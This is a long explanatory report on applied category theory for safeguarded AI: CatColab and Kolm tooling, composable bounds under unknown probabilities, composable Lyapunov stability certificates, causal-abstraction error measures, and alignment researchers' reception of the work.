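CatColab, a related web application from the Topos Institute, already lets several people build a model together. Topos Institute's *CatColab* describes the aim as letting anyone, "from citizen to scientist", add what they understand in a language that suits them, with the software combining the pieces as automatically as possible.

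The current tool is more modest. A user chooses a modelling language, such as Petri nets or stock-and-flow diagrams, and builds a model in a notebook. The software offers analyses suited to that language. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab 0.2* (2025), users could choose a language but not change it. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) adds notebooks for composing models and new ways to analyse Petri nets. Version 0.6 followed in June 2026.

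The software has matured slowly. Slides from the *Second Virtual Workshop on Double Categories* called the first version "pre-alpha". By May 2025 it had reached "an early alpha stage", according to Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025). The institute also uses the software to test new mathematics, so some changes serve researchers more directly than modellers.

CatColab's languages are based on double theories, a relative of DOTS developed by Evan Patterson and others. A double theory describes the kinds of things a modelling language contains, while DOTS describes how to connect and compare systems written in such a language. The two are mathematically separate, but Tim Hosgood linked them in "DOTS from double theories", a November 2025 post on the Topos Institute's blog.

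CatColab's early design treated every model as a small category, which turned out to be too narrow. This approach works well when arrows can be chained. If rain fills a reservoir and a full reservoir lowers the price of electricity, it makes sense to say that rain lowers the price. But chaining an infection flow to a recovery flow does not give a flow from "susceptible" to "recovered", because people must spend time infected first. Patterson (2026), in *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, concluded that many scientific models, including differential equations and stock-and-flow diagrams, "cannot be usefully seen as categories in the small". He proposed letting CatColab treat them as plain sets with structure, while keeping the existing double theories.

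This shows how easily a general-purpose design can fail to cover some of the most common models in science, even when experts build it. It is not a counterexample to DOTS, because in DOTS a stock-and-flow diagram is a whole system and doesn't need to have the internal structure of a category.

A second proposal, CatColab's *0002 DoubleTT*, describes a formal language for writing models as text. A program would translate both text and notebooks into the same internal form, and models could be nested inside one another at multiple levels. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, July 2026) describes work on connecting CatColab to Decapodes, a separate package for simulating several kinds of physics at once.

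CatColab's known users are mostly close to the people who make it. Nathaniel Osgood, the modeller behind StockFlow, wrote a post for the institute about building models with CatColab. According to Topos Institute's *Collaborative Modelling*, the institute had earlier worked on ModelCollab, a web interface for designing epidemic models, with the universities where Osgood and Baez were based. In January 2026, Hosgood and two other researchers held a workshop on formal modelling in global health. The institute also sells consulting on CatColab. These examples don't show wide adoption, but epidemiologists are helping to test the tools.

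### The categorical core and Kolm

ARIA's programme also needs software that other programs, including AI systems, can use directly. The categorical core is supposed to let programmers work with ideas such as functors and have the computer handle them correctly. Baez thought Amar Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two others would build it. Meanwhile, Jade Master was to produce coloured Petri nets as an example application.

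The proofs would go into Kolm, which Dalrymple describes as more of a database than a proof assistant, though it is both. He expects progress to come from very large numbers of AI agents working together, and existing proof assistants were designed for people. In the 2026 programme thesis, Ammann lists what the new infrastructure should do, without naming Kolm:

- It should store models and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, so that software can search and combine them.
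- It should accept a claim as a theorem only with a valid proof.
- When someone adds a fact, it should check only what the addition affects.
- Every agent should have its own copy of the database, and when two copies conflict, the software should identify the rule that they break together.

An engineer on the imaginary island could then correct the battery's capacity while hundreds of agents kept proving statements about the grid in their own copies.

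Dalrymple said that Kolm was on GitHub but at a very early stage. He also plans to connect it to Lean, the established language for computer-checked proofs. People working in Lean could then use Kolm for part of a proof, and people working in Kolm could import theorems already checked in Lean. That would save a great deal of work, but anyone relying on an imported theorem would have to trust Lean's checker as well as Kolm's.

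| | State in 2026 | Known users |
|---|---|---|
| StockFlow and ModelCollab | working software | epidemiologists who work with the developers |
| CatColab | working but still developing; version 0.6 in June | mostly the institute and its collaborators |
| Categorical core | planned in 2025; no known public release | none known |
| Kolm | very early code | none known |
| World-modelling tools based on DOTS | not ready for outsiders; some expected by the end of 2027 | none |

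### Can one framework host every modelling language?

The mathematical half of Ammann's bet on a single framework for every modelling language is fairly safe. To use DOTS, a modeller only has to specify what the systems, interfaces, wirings and maps are, and most modelling languages already define these at least roughly. Each doctrine also saves work, because anyone who supplies its ingredients gets a large body of definitions and theorems.

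The same generality limits what a modeller gains. A language can satisfy every axiom of DOTS without having any interesting property that composes. Spivak's theorem needed an argument specific to steady states, and the cycle in the fire pump would need another. Languages from different doctrines also need translations between them. Libkind and Myers hope to translate many systems into shared-variable form by keeping only certain behaviours, such as trajectories, but this loses anything those behaviours leave out.

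The practical half of the bet is harder to defend. In *Why build a categorical model?*, Hosgood (2026) argued that building a formal categorical model is useful but complex, and considerably easier with the right tools. He also asked what people mean when they say that such a model makes assumptions explicit, and considered a case from the global health workshop. An epidemiologist's program might reset negative populations to zero simply to prevent an error. Anyone translating the program must decide whether that line is part of the theory or just a patch. Making this decision is useful because others can then question it, but it takes time and knowledge of the subject.

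Ammann repeats Dalrymple's comparison with Codd's database model, which makes translating scientific models look easier than it is. Company ledgers were already close to tables, so Codd's users gave up little by adopting them, whereas translating a scientific model that exists only as a program means reconstructing what its authors intended.

AI may make this easier. In September and October 2026 the Topos Institute published two posts on formal modelling with help from large language models. A language model that can read an old simulation could plausibly draft a version in CatColab, but someone who understands both would still have to check that the draft describes the same epidemic as the original program.

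## Composing guarantees: unknown probabilities and stability proofs

The double operadic theory does not settle which safety properties still hold when engineers connect systems. Researchers in ARIA's theory strand have worked this out for two properties that matter in safety claims: a bound on the probability of an event when some of the underlying probabilities are unknown, and stability, meaning that a system settles down again after a disturbance.

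### A coin and a bit of unknown origin

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and compares it with a bit, a single value that is either heads or tails. Nobody knows where the bit comes from or how likely it is to be heads. If the bit doesn't depend on the coin, the two match with probability exactly 1/2. When the bit is heads with probability p, the probability of a match is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½,

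whatever p is. If the bit may depend on the coin, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. A bit that copies the coin always matches it, and a bit that does the opposite never does.

Dalrymple's plan represented Knightian uncertainty with a convex set of probability distributions. For the bit by itself, that set is the same whether or not the bit may depend on the coin, since heads may have any probability from 0 to 1 in both cases. Information about dependence therefore has to come from how the pieces are combined.

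In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) studied this as a problem about programming languages. Their small language has two sources of uncertainty, a fair coin and a draw from an urn of balls marked "true" and "false" in unknown proportions. Each urn supplies only one draw, so nobody can learn the proportions by drawing repeatedly.

They wanted programs in this language to obey the rules that programmers rely on when they rearrange code. Their own example has three possible outcomes, but the coin and the bit run into the same trouble:

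1. Draw the bit, toss the coin and compare them.
2. Toss the coin, draw the bit and compare them. Neither action uses the other's result, so the order should not matter.
3. Toss the coin. If it lands heads, draw the bit and compare; if it lands tails, draw the bit and compare. This just writes the same instruction in both branches.
4. Draw two bits and toss the coin. Compare the coin with the first bit if it lands heads and with the second if it lands tails. Each branch had its own instruction to draw a bit, so one can rename one of the bits and move both draws back to the start.

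The first program gives a match with probability 1/2. The last can give any probability, because if the first bit is heads and the second is tails, the coin always matches. Yet each program follows from the one before by an ordinary rule, so a method that keeps all the rules has to treat the first and the last as equal. The third program causes the ambiguity because it doesn't specify whether the two branches share an urn.

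### Why the standard methods lose the distinction

The most common method represents each program by its convex set of distributions. When one program runs after another, the second can use any distribution in its set for each possible result of the first. If the bit comes first, the coin is fair whatever the bit's value, so the answer is exactly 1/2. If the coin comes first, the bit can have one distribution after heads and another after tails, so the answer can be anything from 0 to 1.

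The method therefore no longer satisfies the rule that the order of two unrelated actions doesn't matter. This is a serious loss for category theorists, because a string diagram doesn't show which of two side-by-side boxes runs first. Without the rule, such a diagram has no single meaning.

Other methods give up other rules, and they have to. Write t + u for a program that tosses a fair coin to choose between t and u, and t ⊕ u for one that uses an unknown bit to choose. Mathematicians already knew the following calculation:

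t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u) = (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t) = (t + u) ⊕ (u + t) = (t + u) ⊕ (t + u) = t + u.

The first equality holds because tossing a coin to choose between two copies of the same program changes nothing. The second swaps the labels on an unknown bit, the third exchanges the order of the coin and the bit, and the fourth swaps the labels on a fair coin. The last removes a choice between identical programs. Each rule looks harmless, but together they make an unknown bit equal to a fair coin. Safety analysts use Knightian uncertainty to distinguish "we don't know" from "fifty-fifty", and this equality removes that distinction.

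### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton repair this by giving every unknown choice a name. Two draws with the same name always produce the same value, while draws with different names may produce different ones. A program then describes a table, with one row for each way of filling in the named bits. If the coin is compared with bit a₁ after heads and with bit a₂ after tails, the table is:

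| a₁ | a₂ | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1/2 |
| heads | tails | 1 |
| tails | heads | 0 |
| tails | tails | 1/2 |

If both branches use the name a₁, only the first and last rows are possible, and the probability is 1/2 in each. The third program in the list above must now specify which names it uses. It equals the first program if it uses one name and the last if it uses two.

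If A is the set of names and X the set of outcomes, a program is a function

2ᴬ → 𝒟X,

where 2ᴬ contains every way of filling in the named bits and 𝒟X every probability distribution over the outcomes. One recovers the convex set by mixing the rows in every possible proportion. Mixing cannot produce a probability above the highest in the table, so the worst row gives the bound.

The calculation that turned an unknown bit into a fair coin now fails at its second equality. Swapping t and u requires recording that the named bit has been flipped. The two halves of the expression then no longer use the bit in the same way, so the third equality does not apply.

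When two teams combine their programs, both may have used the name a₁ for different unknowns. Liell-Cock and Staton therefore give every program a grade, which records the names it uses. Running one program after another keeps their names apart, but the two branches of an "if" may share names. Renaming every unknown consistently leaves the convex set unchanged.

They proved two theorems about the result. Let f and g be programs, g ∘ f the program that runs f and then g, and R the operation that forgets the names and keeps only the convex sets. The first theorem is that

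R(g ∘ f) ⊆ R(g) ∘ R(f).

Composing with names gives a set no larger than the one from the older method, which composes the sets themselves. In the proof, the extra possibilities arise because the older method lets g's unknown take a separate value for each result of f. If f has m possible results and the unknown has b possible values, the older method allows bᵐ combinations, while the named version allows b.

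In their second theorem, Liell-Cock and Staton proved that treating any more programs as equal would either confuse different convex sets or break the rules of composition. This answers the objection that a better theory would need fewer names. The proof uses a program that tosses a coin and then either runs a given program or reveals the bit. On their own, "report the bit" and "report the opposite of the bit" have the same convex set. Inside the larger program, the two sides of the coin always lead to the same result in the first case and to opposite results in the second, so the convex sets differ.

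### What this does to a bound on harm

Suppose the operator on the imaginary island has to take the battery out of service for one of the next 100 nights and picks the night at random. The factory will run one night shift in the same period, and if the two coincide, the island has a blackout. Nobody can give probabilities for the factory's choice of night, so that choice is an unknown with 100 possible values instead of two, which the theory also allows.

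If the factory chooses without knowing the operator's date, the probability of a blackout is exactly 1%. If its managers may hear the date first, the probability can be anything from 0 to 100%. With a limit of 1%, the plan is acceptable only in the first case.

Under the older method, the bound depends on how somebody happened to write the model. It is 1% if the factory's choice comes first and 100% if the operator's does. By the first theorem, discarding the names can only raise the bound. A verifier that used the older method would therefore not approve a dangerous plan that the named version rejects, but it could reject a safe one. In a model with many parts, each connection could loosen the bound further until it was useless.

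The tighter bound depends on an assumption the modeller makes by choosing the names. Using one name for the factory's night means that the factory can't react to the operator's draw. If the managers do hear about the draw, both the model and the 1% figure are wrong. The same question would come up for an attacker or another AI system that might observe a controller's random choices. The modeller has to decide this when choosing names, but the naming method doesn't help them decide correctly.

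ARIA funded the continuation of this work, but not the original result. The May 2024 draft already contains both theorems and lists funding from a Clarendon Scholarship, the European Research Council and the US Air Force's research office. It also acknowledges ARIA's 2023 and 2024 workshops, where imprecise probability became a topic of discussion. A later version adds Safeguarded AI to the list of funders. According to the University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI*, Staton's ARIA project did not start until October 2024 and ran to September 2026.

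### Two stable parts that make an unstable whole

The second result concerns systems that change continuously. Let x and y be the voltage errors at two substations, meaning how far each voltage is from its normal level. Each substation corrects its own error but picks up some of its neighbour's:

x′ = −x + ay and y′ = −y + bx,

where x′ and y′ are rates of change per second and a and b are positive. If the other substation has no error, each error dies away, whatever a and b are. Each part is stable alone.

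When the substations are connected, errors in the ratio √a : √b keep that ratio, and each changes at a rate of √(ab) − 1 times its size. Every other pattern of errors is a mixture of this one and a pattern that always dies away, so the system is stable exactly when √(ab) − 1 is negative, which means ab < 1.

| | a = 0.5, b = 0.8 | a = 2, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each substation alone | stable | stable |
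| ab | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Connected | the slowest errors halve about every 1.9 seconds | some errors double about every 2.6 seconds |

One can solve the equations here, but usually not for a national grid, so engineers use a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system. The number is zero when the system is at rest, and otherwise it is positive and falling. An example is the height of a marble rolling in thick syrup at the bottom of a bowl. One can tell that the marble will end up at the lowest point without calculating its path.

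A Lyapunov function also gives a safe region. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the function 0.8x² + 0.5y² always falls, so if it starts at or below 0.5, it stays there. Neither error can exceed 1 in that region, so equipment that trips when either error exceeds 1 will never trip.

A part that receives input from its neighbours needs a weaker condition, since the input may push the number up. If φ is the function and u the input, the condition is

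φ′ ≤ α(u) − κ(φ),

where α measures how strongly the input can push and κ how fast φ falls without it. Both are zero at zero, and κ rises without limit. A part with such a function is input-to-state stable, which means that its state eventually stays within a distance of rest set by the size of the input. By a standard theorem, every system that is stable in this sense near its resting state has a Lyapunov function of a similar kind, though the theorem doesn't provide a practical way of finding it.

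### Assumptions, guarantees and slack

Proving that each part of a system is stable does not prove that the whole is stable, as the substations show. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) looked for the extra condition under which it does. They started from assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in the 1980s. In this method, one proves that each part behaves well if its neighbours stay within stated limits, and then shows that the neighbours do.

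In the simplest version, time moves in steps and every property either holds or fails. Let φ mean "this state is safe", α "this input is within the assumed limits" and γ "this output is within the promised limits". If u gives a machine's next state and v its output, its certificate consists of two implications:

φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i)), and φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)).

Suppose two neighbouring substations each have an error that becomes, at every step, half its old value plus a quarter of its neighbour's. If both errors are at most 1, the next ones are at most ¾. We can therefore guarantee that each substation's error stays at most 1, assuming its neighbour's does too. The guarantee about the present output depends only on the present state, and the assumption about the present input is needed only for the next state, so the argument isn't circular. If both errors are at most 1 at the start, they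 stay at most 1 by induction.

A machine of this kind is a lens, with output going forward and input coming back. The two implications have the same shape as the lens's two functions, so Capucci and Myers treat a certified machine as a lens between sets that carry a property. The wiring is also a lens and needs its own certificate. The parts' guarantees, together with the whole system's assumptions about its surroundings, must imply every part's assumption. They must also imply the whole system's guarantee. If the wiring and all the parts have certificates, so does the whole system.

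For stability they replaced these yes-or-no properties with quantities. Take bx² as the Lyapunov function of the first substation and ay² as that of the second. Because 2axy is never more than x² + a²y², the first satisfies

(bx²)′ ≤ a²by² − bx²,

and the second satisfies the matching condition with an input term of ab²x². Connecting the two means paying for both input terms out of the amounts by which the functions fall. The input terms add up to

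a²by² + ab²x² = ab(bx² + ay²).

If φ is the sum bx² + ay², the connected system therefore satisfies

φ′ ≤ −(1 − ab)φ.

The connection offsets a fraction ab of the guaranteed fall. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, it offsets 40%, and the remaining 60% is enough to prove that the system settles. With a = 2 and the same b, it would offset 160%, so the proof fails, as it should, because the system is unstable.

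In Capucci and Myers's terms, this fraction is the slack of the wiring. Let α_in be the sum of the parts' assumptions, γ the sum of their guarantees, and α_out the allowance for inputs from outside. The wiring has slack κ if

α_out + κ(γ) ≥ α_in,

and the guarantee of the whole is no larger than γ. When someone builds a system in stages, the slacks add. Their rule is that the whole is stable if, after subtracting the total slack κ, the remainder r − κ(r) still rises from zero without limit. For the substations the remainder is (1 − ab)r, so the rule gives the condition ab < 1 exactly. If an engineer connects several such pairs into a region and that wiring has a slack of 0.5, the total is at most 0.9 and the proof holds. A slack of 0.7 would bring the total to 1.1, and the proof would fail.

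The engineer doesn't have to know a exactly. With b = 0.8, a single certificate covers every value of a up to any chosen limit below 1.25, though someone still has to establish that limit.

### The small-gain theorem

Control engineers have had results of this kind since the 1960s. The gain of a system is the factor by which it can magnify a signal. If y never exceeds 1, for example, x eventually stays at or below about a, so the first substation has gain a. Similarly, the second has gain b. A signal that travels once round the loop grows by at most a factor of ab. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if the product of the gains is below 1. By the 1990s engineers had extended the theorem to input-to-state stable systems whose gains vary with the size of the signal, and they later extended it to networks.

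For the two substations, the small-gain theorem and the slack calculation give the same condition. They also share a weakness, because the separate certificates record only the size of the neighbour's influence, not its direction. Suppose the second substation reacts in the opposite direction, so that y′ = −y − bx. The connected system is now stable for every a and b, because each substation's influence counteracts the other's. The function bx² + ay² proves this, since the cross terms in its derivative cancel and the function falls at twice its own value per second. But with a = 2 and b = 0.8 the slack is still 1.6, and no other weights in front of x² and y² reduce it, so the compositional proof fails even though the system is stable.

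A failed check can also result from a bad choice of certificate. For stability, Capucci and Myers work out only the series connection, in which one system feeds a second without feedback. Control theorists already knew that two input-to-state stable systems in series are always stable. If the second system is y′ = −y + 10x and the Lyapunov functions are x² and y², the slack is 100 and the check fails badly. Replacing x² with 200x² reduces the slack to ½, and the check succeeds for the same two systems.

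The theorem does not explain how to find functions and weights that fit together. In *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) point out that designing assume-guarantee contracts is much harder than using given ones, especially in loops. They developed a method for networks of linear systems that influence one another weakly and face disturbances. It addresses the part of the problem that Capucci and Myers leave open, without needing category theory.

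### What the categorical form adds

The categorical version helps organise a proof but doesn't produce a sharper stability test than the small-gain theorem. The wiring has its own certificate, which refers only to the assumptions and guarantees at the interfaces. If an engineer replaces a transformer, the new one needs its own certificate, but the rest of the proof still holds as long as the new transformer has the same assumptions and guarantees. Dalrymple asked for this in his 2024 call.

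The yes-or-no version of the scheme also covers machines whose next state is fully determined, one of several possibilities, or random, as long as one defines when a set of possible states or a probability distribution is safe. Researchers had already studied assume-guarantee reasoning for ordinary machines, but Capucci and Myers knew of no earlier categorical treatment.

Under a second rule, if a detailed model simplifies to a coarser one in the sense of the double operadic theory, a certificate for the coarser model also certifies the detailed one. A stability certificate carries over only if the simplification does not merge any other state with the resting state. Otherwise, someone could ignore one of two unconnected substations, prove that the other settles down, and wrongly conclude that both do.

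Capucci and Myers prove a general theorem that turns a suitable notion of certificate into a compositional theory. The theorem does not apply to Lyapunov functions because it has no place for slack, and without slack the certificates do not combine well in practice. They had to build the stability version separately in an appendix. That version follows the same pattern as the general theory, but another kind of quantitative certificate might also need a separate construction.

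### How far the results reach

| | Unknown probabilities | Lyapunov functions |
|---|---|---|
| Main worked example | one coin, two unknown bits, three outcomes | two systems in series, with no specific equations |
| Time | a limited number of unknown choices | continuous, with no end |
| Uncertainty | random and Knightian | disturbances of limited size, no probabilities |
| Neural networks | not treated | not treated |
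| Implementation | none described | left to future work |

Both sets of examples are tiny. Size is an obstacle for unknown probabilities, because 30 named bits already give a table with about a billion rows. A practical tool would have to find the worst row without listing them all. The theory also excludes programs that may make an unlimited number of unknown choices, such as a controller that faces a new unknown every hour for as long as it runs. Liell-Cock and Staton list support for such programs as future work. They also leave open how to update a model with data, which an operator would want to do as forecasts came in.

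The stability rule should scale better, at least for linear systems like the substations. Each part adds one weight and a few inequalities, and for certificates built from squares, standard software can search for the weights of thousands of parts at once. Nonlinear parts are harder because someone first has to find a Lyapunov function for each. Capucci and Myers give no algorithm for finding the weights or the Lyapunov functions.

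Their theorem allows neural networks. Suppose a network N controls a single substation, so that x′ = −x + aN(x), and N's output is never more than L times as large as the voltage error. By the same calculation as before, the slack is a²L², and the system is stable if aL is below 1. It is difficult to prove the limit L for a network with millions of parameters, over every input it might receive, and the assume-guarantee rule does not provide a way to do so.

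In ARIA's 2026 programme thesis, Ammann hopes to use neural networks for the certificates as well. She calls Lyapunov functions the canonical example of a certificate. When nobody can write the function by hand, as for a neural network that controls a power grid, developers could train a second network to act as the function and check it with a small trusted program. Her reading list includes Capucci and Myers's paper alongside earlier work on training such networks. If the rule for composing certificates worked in practice, each trained function would need to cover only one part of the grid, which should make training and checking easier.

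The programme's sample specification is an upper limit on the probability of harm, and neither result provides such a limit for a system that runs indefinitely. Stability in Capucci and Myers's sense involves no probabilities, and the named unknowns require a limited number of choices. Capucci and Myers plan to extend their method to supermartingale certificates, which Giacobbe's team studies. These certificates are the counterparts of Lyapunov functions for random systems. The extension would still need a way to handle unknown probabilities, such as those of the island's wind.

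## How alignment researchers and category theorists have received the work

Few alignment researchers have published an assessment of category theory itself. They more often argue about agent foundations or guaranteed safe AI, and judge the categorical work only as part of these broader programs. Three complaints tend to be confused with one another. Some critics think the mathematics is unnecessary because plainer methods would give the same results. Some think it will be ready too late to affect advanced AI. Others think it can only show that engineered systems do what their designers specified, and has little to offer on the goals of an advanced AI. These views are independent, and each needs different evidence.

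### Insight into agency, eventually

People who like the mathematics often expect its benefits to be distant. In a LessWrong discussion from around 2022, one commenter praised Baez's work on black boxing, which describes an open system only by what an observer can see at its interface. The commenter expected such work to bring serious insight into agency eventually, but thought researchers were still quite far from it. The other participant hoped for something as simple and new as differential equations once were, and wondered whether category theory was a very roundabout way to get there.

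Another enthusiast on the forum gave a more specific reason for using string diagrams, which is that they show how information passes from earlier events to later ones and which parts cannot influence each other. The same person said they understood much less well why commutative diagrams, in which every route between two points gives the same result, should help with neural networks.

The best-known agent foundations researchers have said little about category theory recently, so their choice of tools has to serve as evidence of their views. Wentworth had doubts in 2020 about what category theory adds, and Garrabrant moved away from it soon afterwards. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists newer work by Wentworth on variables that different minds would share and by Garrabrant on a successor to finite factored sets. It also lists Kosoy's bounds on regret and Demski's work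 on how an agent could trust a modified version of itself. None of the titles mentions category theory, though titles are weak evidence about methods.

Interest may be growing. In March 2026, a user called Moby-Dick started a discussion on a forum for category theorists, *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, by asking who else was applying the theory to alignment. Jonty Male replied that agent foundations researchers were using more and more tools from applied category theory. He said people at a conference then under way were discussing several papers, including one he linked to, Baltieri and colleagues' work on the internal model principle. Capucci is one of its four authors, so this shows agent foundations researchers reading categorical work more than producing it.

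### Theories without tests

In 2026 an essay on LessWrong compared agent foundations with the psychoanalysis of Jacques Lacan, who wrote some of his claims as graphs and equations. The essayist complained that people build theories on top of other theories until the result predicts very little, and wanted researchers to state their assumptions explicitly, as axioms if possible.

A reader who had given a talk about agent foundations in Tokyo sympathised. The field's theories are meant to apply to any agent, and since 2022 some machines have been able to at least simulate agency. The reader wondered why nobody had worked out whether ChatGPT's internal computations follow one of the field's decision theories, or whether Gemini updates its beliefs as Kosoy's theory describes. Most attempts the reader knew of just asked the models questions, which doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency.

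Another reader defended the field, arguing that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist, so researchers can learn about it in advance only through theory. Others answered that researchers can probably learn something about future systems from today's, since what companies build next depends on what they have already built.

The defence is a good reason to do theory, but it doesn't explain why researchers leave untested a theory that they could test. One reader suggested trying an agent foundations analysis on a DeepSeek model whose design and training are public. The categorical theories of agency would benefit from a similar test. Neither Cartesian frames nor Virgo and colleagues' theorem has yet produced a falsifiable prediction about a trained network.

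### Measuring what a simplification loses

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is a better place to test whether category theory is useful. Its researchers have real networks to examine, and they already use a theory of abstraction to study whether a simple description, such as "it adds the first two numbers and then the third", is true of a network with millions of parameters.

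In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021), Rischel and Weichwald studied how to measure the error when one causal model simplifies another. A causal model predicts what happens when someone intervenes, for example by turning a dial, and what happens when they only observe.

Suppose a heater's dial has three settings, and a simpler model distinguishes only "off" from "on":

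| Dial | Chance of a warm room, detailed model | Setting in the simpler model | Chance of a warm room, simpler model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | 10% | off | 10% | 0 points |
| low | 80% | on | 85% | 5 points |
| high | 90% | on | 85% | 5 points |

One can predict the effect of turning the dial to "low" by using the detailed model and translating its answer into the simpler model's terms, or by translating "low" into "on" and then using the simpler model. The gap between the two answers is the error for that intervention. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023), which uses Rischel's definitions, takes the overall error to be the largest error across all the interventions considered, which is 5 points here. An abstraction with no error is called consistent and satisfies the condition Wentworth set for his pot of water.

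Taking the worst case matters. If the residents nearly always choose "high", a simpler model that gives 90% for "on" will match their records almost perfectly, but it will be wrong by 10 points whenever somebody chooses "low".

Rischel and Weichwald wanted the total error from simplifying a model in stages to be no more than the sum of the errors at each stage. Suppose someone replaces the simpler model with a rule of thumb that the room is never warm with the heater off and is warm 90% of the time with it on. Compared with the simpler model, the rule is wrong by 10 points for "off" and 5 for "on", and the larger figure, 10 points, is the error for this step. The first step had an error of 5 points, so the two steps together can be wrong by at most 15. Compared directly with the detailed model, the rule is wrong by 10 points, which is within that limit.

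The general argument is short. Let P, Q and R be the three models, each of which turns a setting into probabilities for the outcomes. Let α translate from the first model to the second and β from the second to the third. If d is the largest distance between two sets of predictions over all settings, then

d(βαP, Rβα) ≤ d(βαP, βQα) + d(βQα, Rβα) ≤ d(αP, Qα) + d(βQ, Rβ).

The first step holds because the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third. The second holds because translating two predictions in the same way cannot move them further apart. Any measure of distance with these two properties will do. The example uses the difference in probability, while Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. In categorical terms, the models' predictions are arrows in a category where any two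 arrows between the same objects have a distance, and composing both with the same arrow never increases it.

This would be useful to someone auditing an AI system. Researchers might simplify a network from single neurons to groups of neurons, then to an algorithm, and finally to a page of English. If the error at each stage had a known limit, the auditor could read the page and know how far its predictions could be from the network's behaviour. But the limits add up, so after twenty stages with a limit of 5 points each, the total would be 100 points and the guarantee would be meaningless.

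### What people who study neural networks use

Interpretability researchers usually test such descriptions by swapping activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two and stores the result in a particular place. She runs it on 1, 2 and 5, then on 4, 3 and 9. She then copies the contents of that place from the second run into the first. If she is right, the network should now answer 12 (7 + 5) instead of 8. She repeats this with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the network gives the answer she predicted.

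This test uses the idea of causal abstraction but not the categorical measure of error, which is based on the worst case. If the network gives the predicted answer in 99 swaps out of 100, it scores 99% on the test, but the worst-case error is as large as possible because the description was completely wrong once. A safety researcher may care most about that one case. However, researchers usually can't calculate the worst-case error of a large language model because they can't try every input, though they can estimate the average from a sample.

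They could also draw on other definitions of causal abstraction. The 2022 review *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* cites a 2019 paper by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern on abstracting causal models, and a 2020 paper by the same two and Frederick Eberhardt on approximate abstraction. Neither paper's definitions require category theory. The review also cites Rischel and Weichwald, whose special contribution was to make the approximation errors compose.

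Researchers who study causal models have taken up Rischel's work on causal abstraction. "Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions" uses his definitions to learn abstractions from data, and "Causal and Compositional Abstraction" (2026) continues work on the subject. Both papers are about causal models in general and do not directly examine trained networks.

A conversation in late 2025 suggests that few people had taken that step. In *CT for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Adel Ardalan asked category theorists whether they had thought about Atticus Geiger and colleagues' well-known framework for causal abstraction in neural networks. He suspected a connection but couldn't tell what the categories would be. Another participant, Dhurim Cakiqi, sent him two papers, including one by Rischel and Weichwald that was then more than four years old. A third, Noah Chrein, called interpretability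 a moral imperative and thought category theory suited it well, but gave no example of a network that category theory had helped anyone understand better.

For interpretability, the complaint that the mathematics is unnecessary has been correct so far. Researchers do their daily work without it, and most have not yet needed the categorical result, which describes how errors build up over several levels of description. That could change if auditors start to rely on long chains of simplifications.

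The complaint that category theory only adds new notation is less convincing when the hard part of a problem is composition. Liell-Cock and Staton, for example, used it to repair the standard method for unknown probabilities.

### How surveys list the work

The "Shallow review" mentions category theory in its entry on a research agenda called "High-Actuation Spaces". The agenda's supporters worry that current methods for inspecting AI depend on it running on ordinary matrix arithmetic, and may stop working if future AI runs on something different, such as chips modelled on the brain. They want to describe a system's goals with a graph of purposes that doesn't depend on the hardware, and they hope category theory will guarantee that this description is valid. The "Shallow review" lists the Topos Institute among the participants and estimates that the agenda occupies the equivalent of one to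 ten full-time people.

The survey's descriptions of agent foundations, natural abstractions and Kosoy's agenda do not mention category theory. These are also small efforts. The survey estimates that one to ten people work on natural abstractions and three on Kosoy's agenda, compared with more than 100 on testing what AI models can do. It estimates that 10 to 100 people work on guaranteed safe AI, the approach behind ARIA's programme. The *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025* has headings for both formal verification and agent foundations. Its examples of agent foundations are decision theory, bounded rationality, embedded agency and Bayesian inference.

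These lists show that survey writers do not see category theory as a separate field of alignment. It could still matter as a tool, because someone organising a survey by problem would have no reason to list the mathematics separately.

Invitations to speak show that alignment researchers are curious about the work, but not that they use it. Kris Brown of the Topos Institute gave a talk on category theory at an event run by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and brings researchers together. According to FAR.AI's summary, he discussed how the theory could help make AI systems easier to interpret and adapt, and better aligned with the people they affect.

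Category theorists meet similar reserve in other sciences. Capucci told Wolchover it was "a bit true" that they are underdogs whom nobody likes. Hadzihasanovic said that when they offer to rebuild someone's model on better principles, the modeller asks how long it will take, and the honest answer is that it takes a large investment before there is any benefit. Baez and others told Wolchover that the field has made no headway in climate science, where models already work well enough even though their parts are combined without mathematical rigour.

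Alignment researchers also have to decide whether the theory is worth learning, and they have less time to spare. Learning it might take a year, and nobody can yet show them a problem in their own work that it has solved. Tom Leinster, a category theorist at the University of Edinburgh, told Wolchover that StockFlow was "genuinely something that could be used". Epidemiologists can try StockFlow before learning the mathematics, but alignment researchers cannot yet do the same with Safeguarded AI's modelling tools.

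### Is there enough time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and was once the leading advocate of agent foundations, later concluded that advanced AI would arrive too soon for the research to make much difference. David Manheim disagreed in 2023, defending mathematical safety research as a whole without discussing category theory. He had a stake in the question because he founded the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, which later hosted Kosoy's ARIA project.

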